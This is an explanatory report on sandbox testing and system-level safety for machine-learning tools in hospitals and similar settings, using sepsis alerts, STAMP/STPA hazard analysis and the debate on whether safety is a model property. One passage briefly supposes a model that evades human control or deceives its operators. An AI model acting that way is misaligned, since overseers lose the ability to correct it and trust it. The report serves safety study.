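# Sandbox testing and system-level safety for machine learning in high-stakes settings

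## What do "model", "system" and "sandbox" mean here?

Sandbox testing means trying out software where its mistakes can do no harm. Machine learning software gets its behaviour from example data instead of hand-written rules. Testing it in a sandbox matters most in places such as hospitals, police forces and emergency services, where a wrong output can lead to someone being injured, killed or wrongly detained. Developers can test the trained model alone or together with the data feeds, screens, staff and procedures around it. A hospital's sepsis warning tool shows how much these two kinds of test differ.

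### From a score to a treated patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Pan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sepsis*, cite a model-based estimate of about 166 million cases and 21.4 million deaths worldwide in 2021. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs ideally within one hour of recognition when sepsis is probable or the patient may be in septic shock. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they allow up to three hours so that doctors can investigate first.

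In November 2018, Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how it was built. Every five minutes, the software pulls new data from the electronic health record, including vital signs, laboratory results and medications. Once an hour, a neural network uses these data and the patient's background and medical history to estimate the risk of sepsis as a number between 0 and 1. A separate set of ordinary scripts checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis.

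The number affects a patient's care only when staff act on it. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes how they do so. A web application shows every patient in the department as a coloured card: black for those who meet the criteria, then red, orange and yellow for high, medium and low risk. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, working remotely from a tablet, reads the chart of each black or red patient and phones the physician in charge. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the emergency staff order and give the treatment, and the nurse keeps checking until every item on the list is complete.

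Any of these links can fail even when the score is right. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that a physician busy with a resuscitation could be unreachable for an hour or two. Sendak and colleagues report that the data stopped updating once during the six-month pilot. They also found a weakness in the phone calls. Nurses at first called a charge nurse, who then had to pass the message to the bedside, so the team soon had them call the bedside nurse directly.

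### Model, system and deployment context

The model is the trained component that turns an input into a prediction, text or an action. At Duke, it is the neural network, which outputs a prediction. The system is the model together with its data feeds, software, interface, users and procedures. At Duke, this includes the five-minute scripts, the card colours, the nurse and the phone call. The textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* similarly treats the model as one component among many. It uses systems theorist Donella Meadows's definition of a system as a set of connected parts that jointly serve the system's objective within a given environment.

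Recital 97 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, states that models are not AI systems on their own and need further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission applies this to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, and concludes that an agent is typically an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. Safety work needs a broader definition of "system" that includes staff and their procedures, since a hospital can change how an alert affects patients just by changing who receives it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 review, reports that sepsis studies deal inconsistently with who receives the alerts and whether staff can cope with the number of them.

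These terms do not yet have settled definitions. The word "model" is too common to replace, but *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a survey of existing definitions, points out that it fits large language models (the technology behind chatbots) badly because they are not obviously models *of* anything.

The deployment context is the place, population, workflow and purpose in which people use a system. Sepsis Watch covered adults in the emergency department of a large teaching hospital, and its purpose was to prompt a closer look at them. Duke's team did not train the model to detect sepsis in intensive care, so using it there would change the context even if the code stayed the same. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), developers often run into the problem of a changed context when they train a medical imaging system at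 a university hospital and then install it somewhere with very different patients, such as military veterans or people in rural areas.

Results can differ even between two hospitals under the same management. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on COMPOSER, a model that sent alerts to nurses in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Across both, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the researchers' statistical model predicted without the tool. Deaths fell significantly at the "safety net" hospital, which takes patients whether or not they can pay, but not at the specialist referral hospital. The study compared periods before and after the launch without a concurrent control group, so it cannot explain the difference between the hospitals or prove that the alerts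 caused the overall fall.

### What makes a setting high-stakes

A setting is high-stakes when errors can do severe harm, the harm is hard to undo, and it falls on people who did not choose the risk. A bad film recommendation meets none of these conditions. Sepsis care meets all three. The harm is organ damage or death, and time lost before treatment cannot be recovered. Patients who arrive by ambulance also have not chosen the hospital for its software, yet that software may be used on all of them. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four US health systems where software from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, scored all emergency and hospitalised patients for sepsis risk every 15 minutes.

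False alarms are errors too. The SCCM guidelines suggest withholding antimicrobials from patients who are unlikely to have an infection and are not in shock, and Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how COMPOSER's alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. In policing, a false alarm may be a more serious error than a missed case, because it can put an innocent person in jail.

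### Three meanings of "sandbox"

Programmers use "sandbox" to mean a computing environment where software runs without any connection to live records or equipment. Duke's trainers did something similar when they filled a test version of Sepsis Watch with synthetic data and let the nurses practise on it.

People also use "sandbox" for a trial on live cases that is meant to have no effect on them. A more exact name is a silent trial, or shadow mode. The model runs on real cases as they come in, but the people making the decisions cannot see its output. Duke ran a silent trial for three months before launch. This was the first time the tool had run on real-time data, and the team used the trial to reconcile changes in data formats and to settle when the tool should raise an alert. Duke deliberately let a few clinical leaders see the output in order to check it, and instructed them to contact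 the patient's team if they noticed someone who needed immediate action. A hospital could hardly ask them to do otherwise, but this means a silent trial may still affect a patient's care.

A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a legal arrangement under which a regulator and developers test products and rules together in a supervised programme. The EU's AI Act provides for such programmes in Article 57(1), which is listed in the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Joining one does not in itself keep a product's errors away from the public.

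In this report, "sandbox" on its own means a test setting that keeps a system's errors from affecting real people and operations, including both isolated environments and silent trials. The regulators' programmes always appear under their full name.

### Measuring how good the alerts are

A model like Duke's produces a score, and somebody has to set the alert threshold, which is how high the score must be before a nurse is interrupted. Every case then falls into one of four groups: true alerts (true positives, TP), false alerts (false positives, FP), missed cases (false negatives, FN) and people correctly not flagged (true negatives, TN). The basic measures are ratios of these counts.

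| Measure | In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the condition is present | (TP + FN) / all cases |
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the condition who set off an alert | TP / (TP + FN) |
| Specificity | Share of people without the condition who set off no alert | TN / (TN + FP) |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of alerts that are right | TP / (TP + FP) |

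Lowering the threshold catches more true cases (higher sensitivity) but raises more false alarms (lower specificity). A team can't choose the threshold from statistics alone. The team at Duke also considered staffing when it set its threshold, having agreed that one nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold slides from high to low. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, counting ties as half:

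AUROC = P(score with condition > score without) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The measure summarizes performance across all thresholds, but nurses don't work at all of them at once, so the 2025 review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and PPV at the thresholds clinics would use. An AUROC also depends on the patients who produced it. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model, while a 2026 meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside studies and found 0.65.

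Calibration is how closely a model's scores match real frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 turn out to have the condition (formally, P(condition | score = p) = p). AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Dividing every score by two would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking unchanged. Epic's scores run from 0 to 100 and look like percentages, but Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that they are not absolute probabilities. In their data from three hospitals around Boston, alerts at a score of 25 or above had a PPV of 14.5%, so anyone who read 25 as "one in four" would have badly overestimated the risk.

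### Why most alerts can be wrong

If 100 of 10,000 people (1%) have a condition, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 healthy people, which makes 990 false alerts. Of the 1,080 alerts, 90 are correct, or about 8%.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 1,000 |
| True alerts | 90 | 900 |
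| Missed cases | 10 | 100 |
| False alerts | 990 | 900 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 8.3% | 50% |

Nothing about the model differs between the two columns. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

The developers would have to raise specificity from 90% to about 99.1% for half the alerts to be right at a 1% base rate, with sensitivity still at 90%. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, does not show this problem because it is 90% in both columns. At the 1% base rate, a program that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 99%.

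Whether 8% is tolerable depends on what an alert triggers. If it leads to a chart review and a phone call, as at Duke, a hospital may well accept eleven false alerts for each true one. A system that started antibiotics automatically would give them to 990 people who did not need them.

The same arithmetic applies to the results of Wong and colleagues, who tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital visits. For each health system, they picked the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

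| Health system | Base rate | Threshold | AUROC | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUROC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alerts is correct than in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be correct if sepsis were as common there as in Oregon. The alert threshold meant to miss 40% of cases was 37 at Emory and 14 in Michigan, so using Emory's threshold in Michigan would miss far more than 40%.

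The base rate also depends on what counts as a case. Tuttle and colleagues ran Epic's second model silently and analysed the same patients in two ways. They first counted each hospital stay once, using its highest score (for sepsis patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset), and got an AUROC of 0.86 and about 6 false alerts for every true one. They then checked, for each hour of each stay, whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The share of hours followed by sepsis is much smaller than the share of stays with sepsis, and the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, probably because early false alerts muted later, correct ones. Wong and colleagues got better hourly results, with AUROCs of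 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, but their four health systems had each tuned the model to local patients, while Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned version.

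## Why can an accurate model make an unsafe system?

Sensitivity and AUROC measure how well a model sorts cases, but a patient can still be harmed after the model sorts their case correctly. Safety engineers had seen this problem long before machine learning, in chemical plant and spacecraft accidents where every part worked as designed.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave every control where it was and sound an alarm. When a sensor detected that a gearbox was low on oil, the software sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just been added to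 the reactor and the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase. The flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air.

More reliable parts would not have prevented this, because no part had failed. Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, therefore distinguishes reliability from safety, which people often conflate. Reliability is the probability that a part meets its specification over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it sits in.

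The Mars Polar Lander crashed in the same way, as Leveson discusses in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, but the software treated it as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early. In lecture slides on the battery fires aboard Boeing's 787, John Thomas (2016) also concludes that the software met all its requirements and that the requirements were unsafe. The software shut down electronics, including the ventilation, so smoke could not leave the cabin.

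A system can also be safe even if its parts are unreliable. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to "stop" if the cable broke, so a broken cable delayed trains without causing collisions. Improving a part can make an accident worse. A gas tank with thicker walls bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the explosion is more violent. A thinner tank with a relief valve may protect people better.

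### Accidents as failures of control

Investigators usually explain an accident as a chain of events and look for the event that started it. Leveson objects that they have to choose where to stop. In 1995, an American Airlines pilot approaching Cali in Colombia typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer instead selected Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Investigators could explain the crash entirely by the pilot's error, by the paper chart, which labelled Rozo "R" although the computer needed the full name, or by the computer's display, which did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. If they stop at the pilot's error, the chart and display stay in use unchanged and could mislead another crew.

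Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to control how parts behave together. Analysts begin with safety constraints, which are conditions the system must always maintain. At the reactor, one constraint was that cooling water must flow whenever catalyst is added. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what enforces each constraint, from the valve software up to operators, managers and regulators, and what commands and feedback pass between them. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which Leveson calls a "process model", a term unrelated to machine learning. Accidents become possible when this picture is wrong, when a command comes too late or has no effect, or when nobody has the job of enforcing a constraint.

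The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, had most of these faults. The crew member who normally closed the bow doors was asleep in his cabin. An officer was supposed to stay and check the doors, but officers often went up to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule. The captain could not see the doors from there and had no indicator light, so he had to assume they were shut. Water flooded the open car deck and 193 people died. A sister ship had once made the same crossing safely with its doors open, which shows that a good record can be weak evidence that a hazard is absent.

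Safety controls can also weaken slowly. Before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the plant's owners had cut staff, postponed maintenance and removed refrigeration, each time to save money. Leveson argues that by then almost any slip could have set off the disaster. Controls can weaken in the same way after a model is launched. For example, a hospital might test an alert system with two nurses on duty and later run it with one, which changes the system even if the software stays the same.

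Sepsis Watch, the Duke tool, fits the same description. A reasonable constraint would be that no patient with probable septic shock waits more than an hour for treatment. The nurse monitors the department through coloured cards, so when the data feed stopped during the pilot, the cards could have been out of date however accurate the neural network was. Engineers use a companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to look for problems like this before an accident.

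### Building with a part that makes mistakes

The reactor's software had a specification, though a bad one. A learned model has only examples, and often nobody can state the right output for every input. Christian Kästner, in the textbook chapter *Safety*, therefore advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do not cause accidents.

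By this standard, much research on "safe" models is about reliability. Robustness is an example. A model *f* is robust around an input *x* if every similar input gets the same answer:

for all x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, f(x) = f(x′)

Here *d* measures how different two inputs are, and ε is the largest difference that should not matter. A sign detector that is robust in this sense still recognises a stop sign when the picture is slightly rotated or blurred. But a detector that called every sign a speed limit would also satisfy the formula. Kästner recommends using robustness as one building block, for instance to decide when a system should ignore the model and switch to a backup. Other protections are outside the model, such as hard limits on what the software may do and ways to undo its actions.

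The best image classifier in the National Academies' 2025 report labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Its 3% error rate is 30 million times a common target for safety-critical systems, which is one error in a billion. The comparison is rough, since ImageNet measures errors per picture and safety standards often measure dangerous failures per hour. The committee concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close this gap on their own, so the rest of the system has to make up the difference.

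In principle, additional safeguards can reduce the risk from a model's errors. If six safeguards each missed 3% of dangerous cases and failed independently, all six would fail together less than once in a billion cases (0.03⁶ ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰). But independence is hard to achieve. A second camera adds little in fog that blinds the first, so the committee suggests radar and lidar, which can work when cameras do not. Safeguards also introduce faults. According to Leveson, when NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, every software problem came from the extra code that managed the backup, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

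Some safeguards are learned from data. A driver assistance system meant for clear daylight needs a detector for fog and darkness, and a trained detector will make mistakes too. Engineers can test a detector for unfamiliar objects by holding some objects back from training. The resulting error rate is valid only if those objects resemble the ones the vehicle will meet later, and the National Academies point out that nobody can check this before deployment. They also describe evaluating a complete system in its real setting as "largely a green field", with little published work on how to do it.

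The committee studied physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, and its account stops at the end of 2024.

### One model, two reviewers

Many organisations use a person as the main safeguard. Consider a hypothetical model that misses 5% of dangerous cases, with a reviewer checking everything the model has cleared. A reviewer who examines each case independently might catch 80% of the model's misses, leaving 1% of dangerous cases undetected. A reviewer who usually defers to the model might catch only 20%, leaving 4% undetected. The same arithmetic applies to any system of this kind.

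| Out of 10,000 dangerous cases | Independent reviewer | Deferring reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model misses | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewer catches | 400 | 100 |
| System misses | 100 (1%) | 400 (4%) |

The model is identical in both columns, yet the system with the deferring reviewer misses four times as many cases. In general:

system miss rate = m × (1 − c)

where *m* is the model's miss rate and *c* is the share of those misses that the reviewer catches. Developers who halved the model's misses to 2.5% but kept the deferring reviewer would get a system that misses 2%, still twice the rate of the worse model with the independent reviewer.

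A more accurate model can make the system less safe. If the model's miss rate falls from 5% to 3%, reviewers will find it right more often and may check less carefully. If they then catch only 50% of its misses instead of 80%, the system's miss rate rises from 1% to 1.5%. Researchers have studied how far people behave this way in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

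*c* must be measured on cases that the model missed. A radiologist who finds 80% of tumours when working alone may find far fewer of those the model missed, because a blurred scan is hard for both. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the independent reviewer also checked the model's alerts and wrongly dismissed 2% of the 9,500 correct ones, the system would miss another 190 cases, raising its miss rate to 2.9%.

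### Why organisations leave the gaps open

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) look to past disasters to explain why capable organisations tolerate such weaknesses. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book criticising carmakers for blaming crashes on drivers and roads. AUC is another name for AUROC. They identify six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned: organisations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators.

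When people misjudge a risk, someone often already had the knowledge they needed. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned that cold weather could stop the rubber seals in its rockets from working, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. In the 1980s, people trusted the design of the Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, too much and discounted early incidents, and several patients died. Kroll and colleagues give a machine learning example, a model that US healthcare organisations used to select patients for extra care. Its developers were looking out for bias, but they used past healthcare costs to stand in for medical need. Less is spent on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. More accurate cost predictions would not have fixed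 this.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how commercial pressure can lead a company to rely too much on a successful test. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. In machine learning terms, Boeing relied on a test from a different deployment context.

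Two of the other cases involved haste. The US Navy lost the submarine *Scorpion* after cutting safety work from an overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, although investigators never established exactly why it sank. At Chernobyl, managers delayed a safety test until late at night so that the power station could keep supplying factories that had production quotas to meet. The late shift then ran the test without recognising how dangerous the reactor had become.

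Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test which showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings, and responded by changing assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and the resulting run on its deposits destroyed it. A developer makes the same mistake by responding to an unwelcome test result by removing from the test data the hospital where the model performed worst.

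The person overseeing an automated system may also be blamed when it fails. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they could barely control. They add that people make poor backups for automation, because someone who is only watching loses track of the situation. A nurse who has to catch a chatbot's bad drug advice is in a similar position.

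The remedies Kroll and colleagues discuss depend on who has authority. A company can appoint an official critic, but in experiments, devil's advocates had limited effect when colleagues knew the dissent was a formality. Kroll and colleagues are more hopeful about error budgets, a practice from large internet companies. Managers agree in advance how much failure a service may have, and new launches are paused once it exceeds that amount. Executives can still overrule the limit, but this is deliberately made difficult.

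These cases show how accidents can happen, but not how often. Kroll and colleagues chose them because they ended in disaster, and did not include organisations that rushed just as much without an accident. The cases also do not show which remedy reduces accidents, or by how much. Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP works for software that learns its behaviour from examples, and they warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passed a STAMP analysis.

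### Is safety ever a property of the model?

In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the argument to large language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, focusing on misuse. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

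Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious websites. A company that runs its own model can also monitor accounts, which is easier than judging single requests because an account may have made hundreds of them. They still see some value in training models to refuse. They accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever the context, and say their argument applies less strongly to failures other than misuse.

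In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agreed with many of these points but rejected the general rule. O'Keefe argued that some protections make sense in the model and others in the system or the deployment context, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement.

Engineers who use Leveson's theory set constraints for the whole system and then divide the work of enforcing them among the parts. At the reactor, they could have required the software to keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve was open. They can also give a model a constraint to enforce, if it has the information it needs to do so. A request for sexual images of children is enough to show that the model should refuse, but a request for an email about a deadline doesn't show whether the email will be used to cause harm.

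The case for working on the model is strongest when a danger in it would affect every product that uses it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a particular context of use, from "upstream" concerns such as a model's ability to evade human control. If a model tended to deceive its operators, every hospital and police force using it would have the problem, and few could detect it themselves. Fixing it once, in the model, would be far more practical than having each of them build a defence.

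Narayanan and Kapoor argued that information on making pathogens was already online and that the difficulty of the laboratory work would hold attackers back. Later evidence has weakened the second premise, because models can now help with some of the expertise this work requires. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on biological risks, cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, and a trial by Anthropic in which help from Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53. Both models date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. The essay acknowledges that answering questions is not the same as producing a weapon.

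This evidence makes misuse a more serious concern, but it doesn't settle whether the defences should go inside or outside the model. A biologist and a terrorist may ask the same question, so the wording alone may not reveal who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes giving sensitive answers only to users whose identity the provider has verified, though the proposal is an untested conceptual framework. Leading developers already combine defences inside and outside the model. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) covers protections inside models as well as separate filters and user monitoring.

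The disagreement matters most when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers, usually with no monitoring, as *The Open-Weight Problem* explains. They can also remove any filter around it, so the developer can only put safeguards in the weights themselves, which supports O'Keefe. Yet *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* notes that further training can wear away such safeguards, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against relying on them. For biological weapons, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* suggests controlling physical steps such as DNA synthesis and access to specialised equipment, since an attacker would need them whichever model gave the advice.

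## How are hazards found before tests are written?

A team that bases its test plan on a model's accuracy measures will test only for hazards that affect those measures. The team calculates sensitivity or AUROC from a file of past cases, each with a score and an outcome. The file doesn't show which nurse was on duty, whether an alert arrived or what the doctor took it to mean, so a hazard in any of these will not affect either measure.

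*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) analyses the hazards of a Dutch model meant to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies before anyone suspects it. One hazard it lists is that the training data might contain entries, such as an order for a blood test, that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that learned to rely on such entries could score very well on stored cases but flag only the babies whose doctors already suspected sepsis.

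Safety engineers look for hazards before they decide what to measure. STPA, the companion method to Leveson's theory of accidents, works back from harms to the actions that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe it in *STPA Handbook* as a worst-case method. Analysts do not estimate how likely a dangerous action is, and they list it even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work.

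### The four steps of STPA

Analysts begin by naming losses and hazards. A loss is anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, and it must be something the designers can control. If a nuclear power station releases radioactive material, the number of people hurt depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control, so the hazard is the release. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and leaving causes off it. For example, an aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground is a hazard, and brake failure is a possible cause. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that aircraft must keep a minimum distance from other objects.

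The next step is to draw the control structure, with whoever has the most authority at the top, commands running down and feedback running up. Including a command does not imply that it will be obeyed. The drawing alone sometimes exposes a fault, such as a person who has to give a command without the information needed to choose the right one, or two people who can give conflicting commands without knowing it.

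Analysts then go through each command and ask when it would lead to a hazard. They consider four kinds of unsafe control action, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes:

- Not given: the brakes do not come on after landing.
- Given when harmful: the brakes come on during a normal take-off.
- Mistimed or out of order: the brakes come on too long after touchdown.
- Stopped too soon or kept on too long: the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed.

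A complete entry lists the controller, the kind of unsafe action, the command, the context and the hazard. The context is essential because a command such as braking is dangerous only in some situations. If it were unsafe in every situation, engineers would never have included it.

The last step is to find the scenarios that could cause each unsafe action. A controller may have an incorrect model of the situation, feedback may be late or missing, or the rule for choosing a command may be flawed. Analysts also consider commands that are sent correctly but never received.

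### A worked example: an invented sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital plans to introduce a sepsis alert on its general wards. Every 15 minutes, software scores each patient using the electronic record. If the score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to the patient's nurse's phone and shows the patient's name on a screen at the nurses' station. The nurse must examine the patient and, if worried, call a doctor, who decides on tests and antibiotics. If the nurse dismisses the alert, the software mutes further alerts about that patient for eight hours.

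The hospital wants to avoid three losses: harm from untreated sepsis, harm from unnecessary treatment, and harm to other patients whose care suffers. Its analysts name one hazard for each loss.

- H1: A patient with probable sepsis waits more than an hour for antibiotics.
- H2: A patient who is unlikely to have an infection receives antibiotics.
- H3: Nurses spend so long on alerts that other patients miss care.

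A committee of doctors and nurses is at the top of the control structure. It sets the threshold and the length of the mute, and receives a monthly report. The software is below the committee. It takes data from patient records and the staff roster, and sends alerts to nurses. The nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor gives orders that the nurse carries out. The patient is at the bottom. Vital signs and laboratory results pass up through the record to the software, the nurse and the doctor.

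The software is above the nurse in the diagram only because this hospital requires nurses to respond to its alerts. If nurses were free to ignore an alert, it would be information rather than a command. For this reason, Rismani and colleagues drew two diagrams of the tool for premature babies, one with the physician in charge and one with the software above the physician.

The drawing already shows that the software can register when someone opens an alert but receives no signal when a nurse examines the patient, so it can't pass a neglected case to somebody else. The analysts now list unsafe actions. For each one, they write a scenario, a sandbox test and an acceptance criterion (a result, fixed in advance, that the system must reach). The numbers here are illustrative, and a real hospital would have to agree on them with its staff.

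| Unsafe action | How it could happen | Sandbox test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given: the software sends no alert for a patient with probable sepsis (H1) | Laboratory results stop arriving, and the software treats missing values as normal | Replay stored cases on a copy of the record system and cut the laboratory feed 60 times | A "data missing" warning appears within 15 minutes every time |
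| Given when harmful: the software sends more alerts than nurses can check (H3) | Winter infections push many scores over the threshold at once | Replay the busiest week of last winter | No nurse receives more than four alerts in an hour |
| Given when harmful: a doctor orders antibiotics for a patient unlikely to have an infection (H2) | The doctor reads the alert as a diagnosis | Doctors treat simulated patients without infections, with a false alert shown for a random half | Doctors order antibiotics at most 5 percentage points more often when they see the alert |
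| Mistimed: the alert reaches a nurse after shift change (H1) | The software still has the old roster and alerts a nurse who has gone home | Send 300 simulated alerts to test phones around shift changes | A nurse on duty acknowledges every alert within 10 minutes |
| Stopped too soon: a name leaves the screen before anyone examines the patient (H1) | The software clears the name as soon as someone opens the alert | Open 300 simulated alerts and take no further action | Every name stays on the screen |
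| Kept on too long: the mute continues while a patient gets worse (H1) | A nurse rightly dismisses an early alert, and nothing ends the mute when the patient's condition changes | Replay stored cases in which sepsis followed a false alert | A new alert goes out within 15 minutes of the score rising again in at least 95% of cases |

A system could fail every one of these tests even if its model had an excellent AUROC. In the shift-change scenario, nurses hand over at 19:00, but the software does not load the new roster until 19:30. At 19:10 the model correctly identifies a patient with sepsis, and the software sends the alert to a nurse who is on the way home. The patient has to wait until someone else notices, even though the model, the phone and the roster all worked as designed.

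That test uses 300 alerts because, if one alert in 100 went astray, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A run of 300 without a failure is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, so a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000. This assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Alerts sent on a single evening would not be independent, because they would all test the same change of roster.

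The analysts might also remove the scenario instead of testing for it, for example by having the software alert a phone that stays on the ward and passes from nurse to nurse at handover. They would then have to repeat the analysis, because somebody might leave that phone in a drawer.

Analysts should examine safeguards too, because they can also cause harm. The hospital added the mute to protect nurses from repeated alerts (H3), but it can delay treatment (H1). This danger is realistic, because when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute on real hospital data, the alerts performed close to chance.

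### Starting from parts that fail

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older method, which engineers have used since the 1940s. They list the parts of a system or the steps of a process, work out how each could fail, and score every failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, its likelihood and how hard it would be to detect. They then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the highest numbers first:

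risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A crash of the hospital's alert server might score 9 × 2 × 2 = 36, and a flat phone battery 3 × 6 × 2 = 36. A team that looked only at the product would treat them as equally urgent, although the crash would silence alerts on every ward.

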